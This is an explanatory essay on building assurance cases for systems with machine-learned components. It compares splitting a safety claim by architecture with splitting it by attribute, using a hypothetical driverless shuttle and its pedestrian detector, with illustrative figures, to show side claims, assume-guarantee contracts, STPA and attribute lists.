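# Splitting an assurance case for a system with machine learning: by architecture or by attribute

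## Assurance cases and the steps they are built from

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety; other cases concern security, reliability or availability. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". The environment matters because a case for a vehicle in a car park does not justify trusting it on a motorway. European safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and UK nuclear regulation makes them mandatory, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

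The older way to assure a system is to meet a list of objectives. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set out 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reason why meeting them is enough. An assurance case has to include that reason. Assurance cases are most useful for new kinds of system, because nobody yet has the experience to write a good list for them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a study led by the London safety firm Adelard, judged that developers could not rely on standards for components that use machine learning, and organised their analysis around an assurance case instead.

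### A shuttle, and why "safe" is out of reach of evidence

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers at low speed along a fixed route. A camera at the front sends images to a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to mark the people in a scene. A planner uses the detector's output to decide when the shuttle should slow down or stop, and the brakes carry out the decision. Only the detector has learned its function from data.

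The developers want to claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe. They can count how many of the people in a set of test images the detector finds, and they can measure how fast the brakes respond, but they cannot measure safety directly. Bloomfield and colleagues see two obstacles with top claims of this sort: they are too vague, or evidence does not directly support or refute them. Vagueness is easier to fix, since the developers can specify the route, the weather, and how much risk they regard as acceptable. Even then, their measurements do not directly establish the claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates this with almost the same system. The percentage of objects that a vision system identifies correctly under test describes one part in one set of conditions, while the safety of an autonomous car depends on all its parts working together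 and on the traffic around them. Driving the whole shuttle does not remove the difficulty either, because a shuttle that completes a dry week without incident may still fail in the first heavy rain.

The writer of an assurance case replaces the top claim with narrower claims, and replaces those in turn, until a test report or an analysis can settle every claim at the bottom.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and side claims

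CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence) is a notation that Adelard developed for laying out this chain of replacements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or something that bears on it. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples ranging from the adequate safety of a system during shutdown to "Unit testing is complete". An argument explains why certain subclaims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom, usually a reference to a report. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption. The claim of one step serves as a subclaim of the step above it, so the result looks like a tree, although Rushby points out that it need not be one, because a single item of evidence may support several steps.

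The other widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came from the University of York in the 1990s. Its goals, strategies and solutions correspond to the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. According to Rushby, GSN strategies typically work like the decomposition step of CAE.

The side claim states that the subclaims in a step are enough to establish the claim. Without it, a reader could accept every subclaim and still reject the claim. Rushby, who calls it a side-warrant after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, shows the need for it with two arguments of the same form. In the first, a programmer claims that a program will never raise a runtime exception, an error that interrupts it while it runs, because none of its components will raise one. That can be a reasonable inference.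 In the second, an engineer claims that an airplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are safe. This inference fails, since an airplane made of individually safe parts can still crash because of how they work together. Whether an argument of this form holds depends on the property and on how the parts combine, so the author has to write down in the side claim why it holds.

Side claims also cover completeness. Suppose the shuttle's developers show that it is safe while driving and safe while standing at a stop. They also need to show that it is never in any other state, and they would probably find that they had forgotten about it being towed back to the depot. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a set of model arguments that Adelard wrote for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, contains a subtler example. One of its fragments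 replaces the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The side claim is that the requirements capture the property, which means showing that they are well-defined, complete and valid. If the requirements for the pedestrian detector leave out people in wheelchairs, the detector can meet them all and still be unsafe.

In practice, authors often leave these statements out. Bloomfield and colleagues omit many side claims from their outline of a vehicle case to keep it short, and warn that a real case would have to state and justify them. Adelard treats even the argument as optional where the intended audience already understands the step. Rushby objects to the same habit in GSN diagrams, because if nobody writes the justification down, each reader may supply a different one. His objection is stronger for a learned component, because engineers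 have much less settled practice for judging whether one is acceptable than they do for wiring, for example.

### The five blocks

CAE limits its argument steps to five kinds, called blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived them from an empirical analysis of the structure of real cases. The list therefore records how practitioners were already arguing, so it probably covers most of what an author needs. This origin is weaker evidence that any given use of a block is sound, and each use still needs its own side claim. Rushby sees an advantage in the blocks' small size, because an author can state the conditions for one step accurately, whereas the conditions for reusing a whole ready-made argument are much harder to specify.

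Decomposition partitions some aspect of a claim, such as the system itself. Rushby, paraphrasing Adelard's list, includes component, architecture, property, environment, function, mode, configuration and phase of life. He is surprised that hazards are missing, since arguing over each hazard in turn is among the most common ways to argue for safety, and he wonders whether Adelard includes them under environment. For the shuttle, the claim that it is safe on its route could be split into one claim for each stretch of the route, with a side claim that the stretches together cover the whole route.

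In a substitution, the author swaps a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent object. US regulators accept this kind of reasoning for medical devices, where a manufacturer can argue that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The same block applies when the author argues from a model to the real thing. The shuttle's developers would use it if they ran the detector on a laboratory workstation and then made a claim about the detector in the vehicle. The side claim would be that the two computers produce the same outputs from the same images.

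Concretion defines some aspect of a claim more precisely. For example, "acceptably safe" might become the claim that the chance of the shuttle striking a pedestrian during an hour of service stays below a stated limit. This step adds no new fact about the shuttle, but the side claim can still be disputed, because someone has to defend the choice of limit and the decision to leave out other harms, such as a standing passenger falling when the shuttle brakes hard.

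The calculation or proof block applies when a value in a claim follows from other values. For example, the shuttle's stopping distance follows from its speed, the delay between the camera's image and the first brake pressure, and the brakes' deceleration. Rushby also counts a machine-checked formal verification of a design as a calculation.

The last block is evidence incorporation, in which evidence supports a claim directly. For example, a report on brake trials supports the claim that the shuttle's brakes reach the deceleration assumed in the stopping-distance calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose stricter version of CAE is called Assurance 2.0, separate this block sharply from the other four. A reviewer can check the interior steps of a case as logic. Evidence incorporation moves from an observation to a statement about the world, so the reviewer can only judge how strongly the observation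 supports the statement. The brake trials may, for instance, have used new brake pads or an empty vehicle, which would weaken their support for the claim.

The blocks also apply to systems other than vehicles. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a draft argument that an AI model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, relies mainly on decomposition and substitution.

### Defeaters

An author who has spent months supporting a claim will find it hard to notice what is wrong with it. To counter this, assurance practice has borrowed the defeater from logic. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or an argument step, and the case must answer or accept it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds in their templates. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording from the shuttle's trials in which the detector misses a man carrying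 a large umbrella. An undercutting defeater gives grounds to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. If the developers took all their test images in summer, the detector may work well in January, but the test results no longer give much reason to think so.

A defeater can apply to any part of the structure, including a subclaim, an assumption, the choice of argument or the evidence. Typical sources listed by Bloomfield and colleagues are untreated hazards, tests with too little coverage and the personal bias of the people who wrote the case. Answering some defeaters leads to new evidence and subclaims, which change the structure of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts that cannot be fully answered to remain, provided that someone has weighed the risk, consciously accepted it and recorded the decision in the case.

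### What changes when a component has learned its function

A learned component, or ML component, is a part of the system whose function comes from training on data, together with the software and hardware that run it. In the shuttle, it consists of the detector's neural network, the code that feeds images to the network and the processor that runs both.

An engineer decided how the shuttle's brake pressure should respond to a command, wrote the decision down and chose parts to produce that response. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from requirement to specification to hardware. Rushby describes a similar process for conventional safety-critical software, in which developers work in an orderly way from requirements through specifications to executable code, with evidence that each level agrees with the one above. By contrast, nobody wrote a specification of what a pedestrian looks like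 for the shuttle's detector. Its developers chose a network and a collection of labelled images, and a training procedure then adjusted the network's numerical weights until its outputs matched the labels well enough. The developers can specify what they want from the detector ("find every person in the shuttle's path") and they can print out every weight, but there is no intermediate description in which a reviewer could check, for example, how the detector handles a child half hidden by a parked car.

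Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an assurance case can describe the reasons why a system has its properties but cannot create them, so the reasons have to be present in the system's conception and design. They add that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, which lack the structure that would provide them. Bloomfield and colleagues suspected in 2020 that some learned functions, including vision, might be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, while learned planning looked more tractable in principle. Even if vision is unverifiable in this sense, the shuttle's developers can still examine the training images, test the detector, inspect the code that runs it, or design the vehicle so that less depends on it.

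Each of those activities supports a claim about the detector, but the developers need a claim about the shuttle. At some step, the author has to break the claim about the shuttle into smaller claims, including some about the detector. One option is to divide the shuttle into camera, detector, planner and brakes, and make claims about each part and the connections between them. Another is to make separate claims about the reliability, timing and security of the whole shuttle. Should the author divide the top claim by parts or by properties, and what must the author then prove in each case?

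## Splitting a claim by architecture

An author who divides a claim by parts makes an architectural split. The starting point is the claim that a system S has a property G, written G(S). The author replaces it with one claim for each component: P₁(C₁), P₂(C₂) and so on up to Pₙ(Cₙ), where P₁(C₁) means that component C₁ has property P₁. A side claim links these to the original claim:

*If every component Cᵢ has its property Pᵢ, the connections between the components match the design, and the system operates in environment E, then S has property G.*

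The conditions about connections and environment need their own support. A technician can check the finished vehicle's cables and software links against the drawings, and the operator can keep the vehicle on its route. The inference as a whole depends on the design, because a vehicle can match its drawings exactly and still be badly designed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect the evidence for the inference to come from modelling and analysing the system. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, their joint Adelard and EDF (the French utility) paper on nuclear plant control systems, defines the split as dividing a claim into claims about the components "and their interconnections".

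The properties P₁ to Pₙ can differ from one another and from G. Sometimes they are all the same, as in Rushby's example of runtime exceptions, but this rarely works for safety. A camera cannot hit a pedestrian by itself, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about the risk to pedestrians from a claim that the camera is safe. How quickly the camera delivers a clear image matters a great deal to that risk. Bloomfield and colleagues treat safety as a property of the system that may not be relevant to a single component.

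Bishop and colleagues give an example from reliability. The top claim is a limit on how often a protection system fails when the plant needs it. The claims below it concern hardware and software reliability, failures that affect several components at once, the separation of faults, fault diagnosis and repair time. Repair time matters in a system with spare channels because, if a broken channel waits a month for a technician, the plant runs for that month with less protection than the designers intended.

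The same authors also work through an example in which the software of a small control computer is split into an operating system and an application. They claim that the operating system runs in fixed cycles, that signals from the plant do not alter its behaviour, and that it copies values correctly from the input boards to fixed locations in memory. They claim that the application performs the required functions, taking its inputs from those locations, so the claim about the application includes its interface with the operating system. They also claim, separately from either component, that the program running on the machine matches the source code that the analysts examined. The example leaves out timing, and the authors promise to show rigorously that the subclaims imply the top claim but do not yet do so.

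### Parts, functions and lists

An architectural split is easy to confuse with two other kinds of decomposition on Bishop and colleagues' list. (They also include decomposition by attribute, which divides the behaviour of one system into aspects such as timeliness and accuracy.)

Functional decomposition divides what the system does. The shuttle stops for pedestrians, follows its route and keeps its doors shut while moving, and an author could write a claim for each. A function can involve several components, and a component can serve several functions. Stopping for a pedestrian involves the camera, the detector, the planner and the brakes, while the brakes also help the shuttle follow its route by slowing it before bends. Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, argues in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that this decomposition helps a reader interested in one safety function,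 who can find most of the relevant argument in one place. The drawback is that functions can interfere with each other. Kelly suggests discussing the interference either within the case for each function, which is easier to follow, or in a separate case, which is easier to maintain.

An enumeration lists the relevant items and gives evidence for each. The items are often hazards, such as the shuttle hitting a pedestrian, a passenger falling, or the battery catching fire. The side claim must establish that the list is complete and that the hazards do not become worse in combination. Kelly finds that organising a case by hazard makes safety easier to understand, but hazards cut across components and functions, so a company would in effect need a team for each hazard.

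In an architectural split, the side claim has to include how the components work together, as well as a complete list of them. A list of every part of the shuttle would not on its own show that the parts, once assembled, stop it in time.

Companies nevertheless often divide cases by parts, because that is how they divide the work. Kelly gives two practical reasons for breaking up a safety case: separate teams can write the pieces at the same time, and a change to one piece doesn't require reopening all the others. A supplier can also prepare part of a case before it knows the customer. In Kelly's example, the vendor of a real-time operating system can foresee that any buyer will need to show that one process cannot interfere with another's memory. The vendor can prepare the argument and evidence for that claim, but not a complete safety case, because the product will be one component of a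 system the vendor has never seen.

### The shuttle in four parts

Suppose the shuttle's developers want to establish this claim: on a dry road in daylight, the shuttle, travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), stops before it reaches a person standing in its path, provided that the person first appears in an image taken from at least 12 metres away and stays in view. A realistic claim would allow for a small rate of failure, but leaving it out makes the logic easier to follow. The developers write a claim for each of the four components. All the numbers are illustrative.

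| Component | Claim |
|---|---|
| Camera | It takes ten images a second and delivers each one within 0.1 s. |
| Detector | It marks a person in at least two of any three consecutive images, within 0.1 s of receiving each image. |
| Planner | It orders a stop within 0.1 s of receiving the third consecutive image in which the detector has marked the same person in the shuttle's path. |
| Brakes | They reach a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² within 0.3 s of the order and hold it until the shuttle stands still. |

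The planner waits for three images because a reflection in a shop window may look like a person for an instant, and an emergency stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

The developers then calculate the stopping distance. The third image comes 0.2 seconds after the first. The camera, detector and planner each take up to 0.1 seconds to process it, and the brakes need another 0.3, for a total of up to 0.8 seconds. The shuttle covers up to 4 metres in that time. Braking from 5 metres per second at 2.5 m/s² takes 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres. The shuttle therefore stops within 9 metres, with 3 metres to spare.

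Stated briefly, the side claim is that four components with these properties, connected according to the design, will stop the shuttle within 12 metres on a dry road in daylight. Most of what it asserts is implicit in the phrase "connected according to the design".

Some of that content concerns interfaces. The detector marks people in an image, but the planner needs their positions on the road, so it converts image positions to road positions using the camera's mounting angle. If a car-wash brush knocks the camera slightly to one side, the planner may calculate that a person straight ahead is on the pavement. The developers also have to agree where the 12 metres start. If they measure from a camera 1 metre behind the bumper, they have only 2 metres to spare instead of 3.

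Timing needs a similar check. The delays in the table add up to the total delay only if no others occur between them. The vehicle's internal network must deliver the stop order without holding it up behind other messages, and images must not queue up when a crowd at a bus stop gives the detector more work.

The computer and the brake pump also share a battery. When the pump starts, the voltage may drop enough to restart the computer, and the planner would stop sending its order. The engineers would miss this in the brake trials if they ran the pump from a workshop supply. A fault in a shared supply can also disable several components at once, which is a common-cause failure.

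Each component's claim also depends on assumptions about the others. The detector's claim assumes that images are taken through a clean lens, from about the same height as the training images. The brakes' claim assumes that the planner keeps commanding them to brake until the shuttle has stopped. The whole calculation assumes that the shuttle travels at no more than 5 metres per second, which depends on a speed controller that is not in the table.

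### Parts that meet their claims and a shuttle that does not stop

Safety, as Kelly puts it, is not a "sum of parts" property. Rushby's airplane is an example. As an objection to the architectural split, it runs as follows:

1. Whether the shuttle is safe depends on how its components affect one another as well as on what each of them does.
2. A component claim describes one component, and its evidence comes from examining that component.
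3. The same component claims can therefore be true of two shuttles whose components interact differently, one of which stops for pedestrians while the other does not.
4. So the component claims do not establish that the shuttle is safe.

In an example from the developers' own table, a woman stands in the shuttle's path, 12 metres away, partly hidden by a railing. Over nine images, the detector misses her in the third, sixth and ninth and marks her in the rest. Any three consecutive images include two in which it marked her, so the detector meets its claim. The planner restarts its count after each miss. It also meets its claim, because it never receives three marked images in a row.

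Suppose the detector then marks her in the tenth, eleventh and twelfth images. The twelfth image comes 1.1 seconds after the first image, and the camera, detector, planner and brakes need their usual 0.6 seconds to respond. By then the shuttle has travelled 8.5 metres. It needs 5 metres to stop and has 3.5 left, so it hits the woman at about 2.7 metres per second, more than half its original speed. An investigator who later tested the four components against the table would find nothing wrong with any of them.

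The calculation wrongly assumed that the first three images would all be marked, which nothing in the table supported. The detector's claim allows misses, but the planner's claim depends on there being none at the wrong moment, and the side claim is false.

The objection therefore defeats any case that consists only of component claims, but not the architectural split as defined above. That split includes a side claim about how the components work together, and the developers could have discovered that theirs was false. The objection is harder to answer when it is aimed at the side claim itself, which covers every interaction that could matter, because nobody can be sure of having thought of them all. The developers considered the camera's mounting, the network and the battery, and still overlooked the order in which the detector misses people.

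Learned components make this harder because nobody chose the pattern of the detector's misses, and retraining could turn scattered misses into long runs without changing the average miss rate.

### Writing the interfaces down

One reply is to state the interactions explicitly in the case. Kelly proposes giving every piece of a divided safety case a published interface that lists the objectives it addresses, the evidence it presents, the context it defines and everything it needs from other pieces. When one piece relies on another, the case's writers record the agreement between them and check that their evidence and context are consistent. This check would reveal a mismatch if the detector team tested only in daylight but the planner team assumed the service ran until ten at night.

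Kelly also lists the dangers of dividing a case, two of which apply to the shuttle. The case may have no part that deals with interactions, and two teams may miss an objective because each assumes that the other has covered it. The second danger could have led to the collision if the detector's developers expected the planner to tolerate gaps and the planner's developers expected the detector to fill them. For large software systems, a UK defence standard quoted by Kelly suggests adding a top-level case for the safety of the subsystems in combination, which makes someone responsible for the side claim.

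Kelly suggests a "backplane" argument for shared equipment. In many modern aircraft, several functions run on one computing system, and a failure in one can spread to another through shared memory or communication lines. If developers can show once that the system keeps memory separate, and that interference on the communication lines is predictable and manageable, the case for each function has much less to cover. The shuttle's developers could do this for the computer that runs both the detector and the planner. This answers the difficult version of the objection better than a longer list of interactions, because it rules out a whole class of interactions, including ones nobody has thought of. However, it works only for connections that the design does not need. The detector's marks have to reach the planner, and the fatal gap in the marks passed through this intended connection.

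### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract, an idea from computer science, describes an intended connection more exactly. It consists of a finite set of assumptions about a component's surroundings and a guarantee about the component. A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the surroundings, which include the other components, meet the assumptions. The claim P(C) becomes "if A, then P(C)", where A stands for the assumptions. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) uses such contracts to organise assurance cases. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

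In this method, one set of arguments shows that each component satisfies its contract. A second set covers the links, showing that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from an assumption about the whole system's environment. The example system has three components and needs four arguments about contracts, one for each component and one for the system itself, and four about links.

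For the shuttle, the planner's contract would include the assumption that the detector marks a person in each of the first three images in which that person appears. The detector guarantees only two in any three, so its guarantee does not support this assumption. A reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the assumption with the guarantee, without anyone driving the shuttle.

The developers could now try to show that the detector never misses a person in the first three images, but that claim would be very hard to support for a neural network. Or they could change the planner so that it orders a stop when the detector has marked a person in any two of the last three images. The detector's existing guarantee is then enough, because the detector marks the person in at least two of the first three images. The order therefore comes no later than in the original calculation, and the shuttle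 stops within 9 metres.

McGeorge and Glomsrud also expect contracts to limit the work needed after a change. If the developers retrain the detector and can guarantee less about it than before, they have to re-examine the link between detector and planner, but the argument that the planner satisfies its own contract still holds.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the detector guarantees to find people early if hard braking does not blur the images, and the planner guarantees to avoid hard braking if the detector finds people early. Each guarantee assumes the other, so the two contracts alone don't establish either one. One way to fix this is to argue forward in time, by showing that the images are clear when the shuttle sets off and that each guarantee at a given moment depends only on what happened earlier.

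Contracts therefore answer the objection well for interactions that someone has written down, but they do not reveal missing ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that their method gives no insight into how the system behaves, and leave it to subject experts to verify that the contracts are sufficient. If no expert thinks of the battery, the computer may still restart during an emergency stop even though every link in the shuttle's case is sound. A contract also does not make its guarantee easier to prove. Developers still have to find evidence for a guarantee as precise as "two in any three images", and Bloomfield and colleagues judged in 2020 that the available techniques for verifying machine learning were not mature enough to support claims about a learned component's behaviour.

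### Starting from the whole vehicle

Analysts can look for missing interactions by starting from the accident instead of the components. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend discussing requirements at the level of the service the vehicle provides before assigning them to systems and components. They suggest doing this with STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), combined with FRAM, a method for studying the effects of variability. An analyst using STPA identifies the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each action in the system, and asks how each control action could be unsafe, for instance because it is missing, comes too late or ends too soon.

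For the shuttle, these questions lead fairly directly to the faults described above. An analyst who asks how the planner could fail to order a stop with a person ahead may find that its count keeps restarting. Asking how a stop order could end too soon may reveal that the computer restarts when the brake pump draws power. The analyst can ask both questions without knowing which component is to blame, and in these examples every component meets its claim.

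The analysis has to continue as the design changes, because a solution to one problem can create another. The new planner rule makes emergency stops more likely when there is nobody in the road, since the detector now has to mistake a reflection for a person in only two images out of three, so more passengers may fall. Bishop and colleagues therefore add to the architectural split a claim that the developers have identified the hazards in the architecture itself, assessed their effect on the top-level claims and reduced the risks. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, include a similar claim about new hazardous failures at every level of a software design. They allow an author to omit it at some levels, but only after considering how much assurance the case would lose.

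A systematic search using STPA supports the side claim better than the developers' confidence that they have thought of everything, but it still depends on the analysts' map of the system. If the map shows the planner sending commands to the brakes but leaves out the battery that powers both, the analysts may never find the voltage drop by asking about control actions. The defeater "there is an interaction that nobody has considered" so remains attached to the side claim, and the developers have to decide how much searching justifies accepting it.

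## Splitting a claim by attribute

An author can also leave the object whole and divide the property. In an attribute split, the author replaces the claim that an object X has a property Q, written Q(X), with the claims Q₁(X), Q₂(X) and so on up to Qₘ(X). X is the same in all of them, and may be the whole shuttle or one part of it, such as the detector. The side claim is:

*If X has every property Qⱼ in environment E, then X has Q.*

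In an attribute split, the side claim depends largely on what the property Q means. For example, whether a timely, accurate and robust detector counts as "dependable" depends mostly on what the people who rely on it need. The side claim in an architectural split depends on how the parts work together, which engineers can study by modelling the design.

In *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability* (2015), Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues used a simulated power network of 32 substations as an example. They wanted to show that the network kept its critical reliability properties during a cyber-attack. They split this into two claims, that the network never loses more than 20% of its nominal capacity and that each consumer has power at least 99% of the time. The consumers' requirements supported the side claim that these are the critical properties. The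 calculation had to cover each consumer separately, because a good average could hide a few who never had power. Similarly, a detector could find nearly all the people in a set of test images and still miss most wheelchair users, if few of the images showed one.

An author could make the side claim true by defining "dependable" as "timely, accurate and robust". Reviewers could not then dispute this step, but at the level above they could still dispute whether dependability in this sense is enough for the shuttle.

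The side claim also requires all the properties to hold of the same X at the same time. The shuttle's detector gives each possible person a score and marks those that score above a threshold. Suppose one team sets the threshold low and reports that the detector finds almost everyone, while another sets it high and reports almost no false alarms. Both reports are true, but there may be no threshold that gives both results. The author therefore has to fix the network's weights, the computer and the settings before dividing the claim. A design choice can also improve one attribute and worsen another. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of assurance methods, notes that developers who keep a model simple enough to interpret often have to give up some accuracy.

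### Seven attributes of the detector

Bloomfield and colleagues used seven behavioural attributes from the assessment of safety-relevant components. The table lists a claim about the shuttle's detector for each attribute. The numbers are illustrative.

| Attribute | Claim about the detector |
|---|---|
| Functionality | It marks the people in an image, in the right place, whether they are walking, pushing a pram or sitting in a wheelchair. |
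| Performance | It processes each image within 0.1 s and stays within its share of the computer's memory. |
| Reliability | In an hour of normal service, the chance that it fails to mark a person in at least two of any three consecutive images is below 1 in 10,000. |
| Operability | Depot staff can start it, check which version is running and see a warning when it has a fault. |
| Robustness | It still marks people when rain or low sun spoils the image, and it reports an unreadable image instead of crashing. |
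| Availability | It is running and ready for at least 99.9% of the time that the shuttle is in service. |
| Security | Nobody without permission can alter its weights, the images it receives or the marks it sends. |

Reliability and availability are easy to confuse. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, defines reliability as the probability that a component performs its functions without failure for a desired period in specified environments. Availability allows failures if they are short. A detector that crashes once an hour and restarts within a second is available 99.97% of the time, which easily meets the claim in the table. But the shuttle travels 5 metres in that second and then needs its usual 9 metres to stop, so it would hit a person who came into view 12 metres ahead just as the detector crashed.

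Different groups also use the same word for different things. "Performance" in the table means speed and use of resources, but a machine learning engineer would probably read it as accuracy. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from an industrial working group, defines global robustness as the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. It defines local robustness as the extent to which similar inputs produce equivalent responses, and pointwise robustness is a formal version of this. A detector that misses a child in a clear image and in every slightly altered copy is locally robust. The claim "the detector is robust" therefore cannot be checked until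 its author specifies which kind of robustness it refers to.

### An attack on the camera

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their attributes can overlap. In autonomous systems that use machine learning, they find an extensive overlap between security and dependability, in which they include reliability, operability, robustness and availability. Suppose someone at a bus stop shines a strong lamp into the shuttle's camera, and the detector misses a person in the road. This is a failure of security because an outsider altered the image, of robustness because the detector failed under glare, and of functionality because the detector did not mark the person.

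Overlap does not invalidate the inference, because if the seven claims together imply Q, they still do when several of them cover the same event. Lee and colleagues, who classify types of claim, argument and evidence, also regard overlap between their categories as legitimate. Gaps are more dangerous, and an author can create one by trying to remove the overlap. Suppose the shuttle's developers decide that robustness covers the weather and security covers intruders. The robustness team tests the detector in rain and low sun, the security team checks that nobody can break into the vehicle's network, and neither team tests the lamp.

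The developers could test the detector and cite the results under both headings, but a reviewer may then count a single report as two independent reasons for confidence. The report may also be much stronger evidence under one heading than the other. The developers can record how often the sun shines into the camera over a year on the route, so tests on a random sample of the recorded images indicate how often the detector will fail. But an attacker can search for the one angle that blinds the detector and use it every time.

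Netkachova and colleagues instead put the attacks into the environment. Before dividing their top claim, they reworded it to say that the network keeps its properties under specific "design basis attacks", the attacks its designers intend it to withstand. Each property claimed below it then has to hold during those attacks. This fits the advice of Bloomfield and colleagues to consider security whenever decomposing a claim. For the shuttle, environment E would include the person with the lamp, and the claims about functionality, reliability and availability would have to hold with the lamp on. A separate security claim could cover the rest, such as keeping strangers from copying the camera's recordings of passers-by.

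This adds another side claim, that the chosen attacks adequately represent the possible ones. That claim is hard to support, and Netkachova and colleagues simulated only one type of attack, through a substation's firewall. Security specialists would also have to help with every branch of the case. For a camera-based detector, this arrangement still seems better, because all the teams work from one list of attacks and nobody has to decide whether to classify a lamp under weather or under intruders.

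### Why a detector cannot be safe by itself

The seven attributes do not include safety. *Safely Entering the Deep* uses a standard definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health, while its definitions of reliability and robustness refer to a component. The detector, like the shuttle's camera, can injure someone only through what the rest of the vehicle does.

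Suppose a manufacturer installs the same detector, planner and brakes in a vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second, twice the shuttle's speed. The vehicle covers 8 metres during the 0.8-second delay and another 20 metres while braking. (These figures are also illustrative.) If a person appears 12 metres away, the shuttle stops in time because it needs only 9 metres, but the faster vehicle needs 28 and hits the person, even though its detector is identical. If a museum used the same detector to count visitors, missing half of them would not injure anyone.

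The claim "the detector is safe" has no clear meaning until the author says which vehicle the detector is for and restates the claim as something the detector can satisfy, such as marking a person in two of any three images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses an explicit substitution step to replace the claim that an object detection component is "safe enough" with claims about the component's safety-related properties. It develops only reliability, down to a measurable probability of misclassification, and leaves security and interpretability as an undeveloped subcase. The attribute split is incomplete, but readers can see which part is missing.

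Other attributes have the same difficulty. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) criticises ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 international standard that lists quality attributes for AI systems, for mixing attributes of systems with attributes of components. One of the paper's examples is co-existence, a product's ability to work efficiently while sharing its environment and resources with other products, without harming them. The detector's developers cannot test this without the planner, which runs on the same computer, but they can test whether the detector keeps to an agreed share of memory and processor time.

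Lewis and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, sorted 80 groups of attributes by where a developer could test them. They judged 44 testable on the learned component. In 65 groups, including 40 of those 44, the attribute belonged to the system but placed requirements on the component. Only 10 groups concerned the system alone. If their sorting is right, most system attributes place requirements on a learned component, including some whose names make no sense when applied to it, of which safety is probably the clearest example.

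### Lists for learned models

Several authors have listed attributes specifically for machine learning. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* says a trained model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. Most of the methods it reviews support performance and robustness, and only a few support the other two.

Reusability and interpretability also don't belong beside functionality in a split of a claim about behaviour, because they describe what people can do with a model. A detector can be hard to reuse and still find every pedestrian. Reuse can even introduce problems, since a network adapted from an earlier one may inherit its faults. Interpretability can help people find a detector's errors, but it doesn't by itself prevent them.

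They can still affect the case. Suppose the shuttle's developers study the detector's network and find that it recognises people partly by the pavement under their feet. This gives them a defeater for the claim that the detector marks people standing in the road. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that a case purely about behaviour needs no claims about the development process, and that evidence about the process matters only through its effect on claims about the product. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) covers performance and robustness requirements in its argument, and adds other types, such as interpretability, only where they are relevant to the system's safety requirements.

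The *White Paper* has a longer list, which includes auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability and resilience as well as robustness. Its working group considered the full list necessary but not sufficient. Anyone who used it for an attribute split would therefore need a side claim that the listed properties are sufficient, which the working group did not accept.

Lewis and colleagues chose their list more systematically. They took 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two papers, one from the travel company Booking.com and one from academic researchers. Four team members wrote each attribute on a card, merged duplicates and kept those that a developer could test on the component. After several rounds of discussion and a fifth member's help, they had 30 attributes in seven categories. They left out "trustworthiness" because it was a composite of other attributes, which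 makes it a Q in the notation used here rather than one of the Qⱼ.

Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 22 invited practitioners in August and September 2025, who agreed that the attributes were relevant. Together with the sorting, this is decent evidence that the list contains useful attributes and covers most of what its sources cover. But neither the sorting nor the ratings would reveal an attribute that all five sources had overlooked. The sorters also agreed only moderately at first on where attributes belonged (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a different team might well have arrived at a different list. The list was meant as a common vocabulary for agreeing on requirements and tests, and such a vocabulary does not need to be complete.

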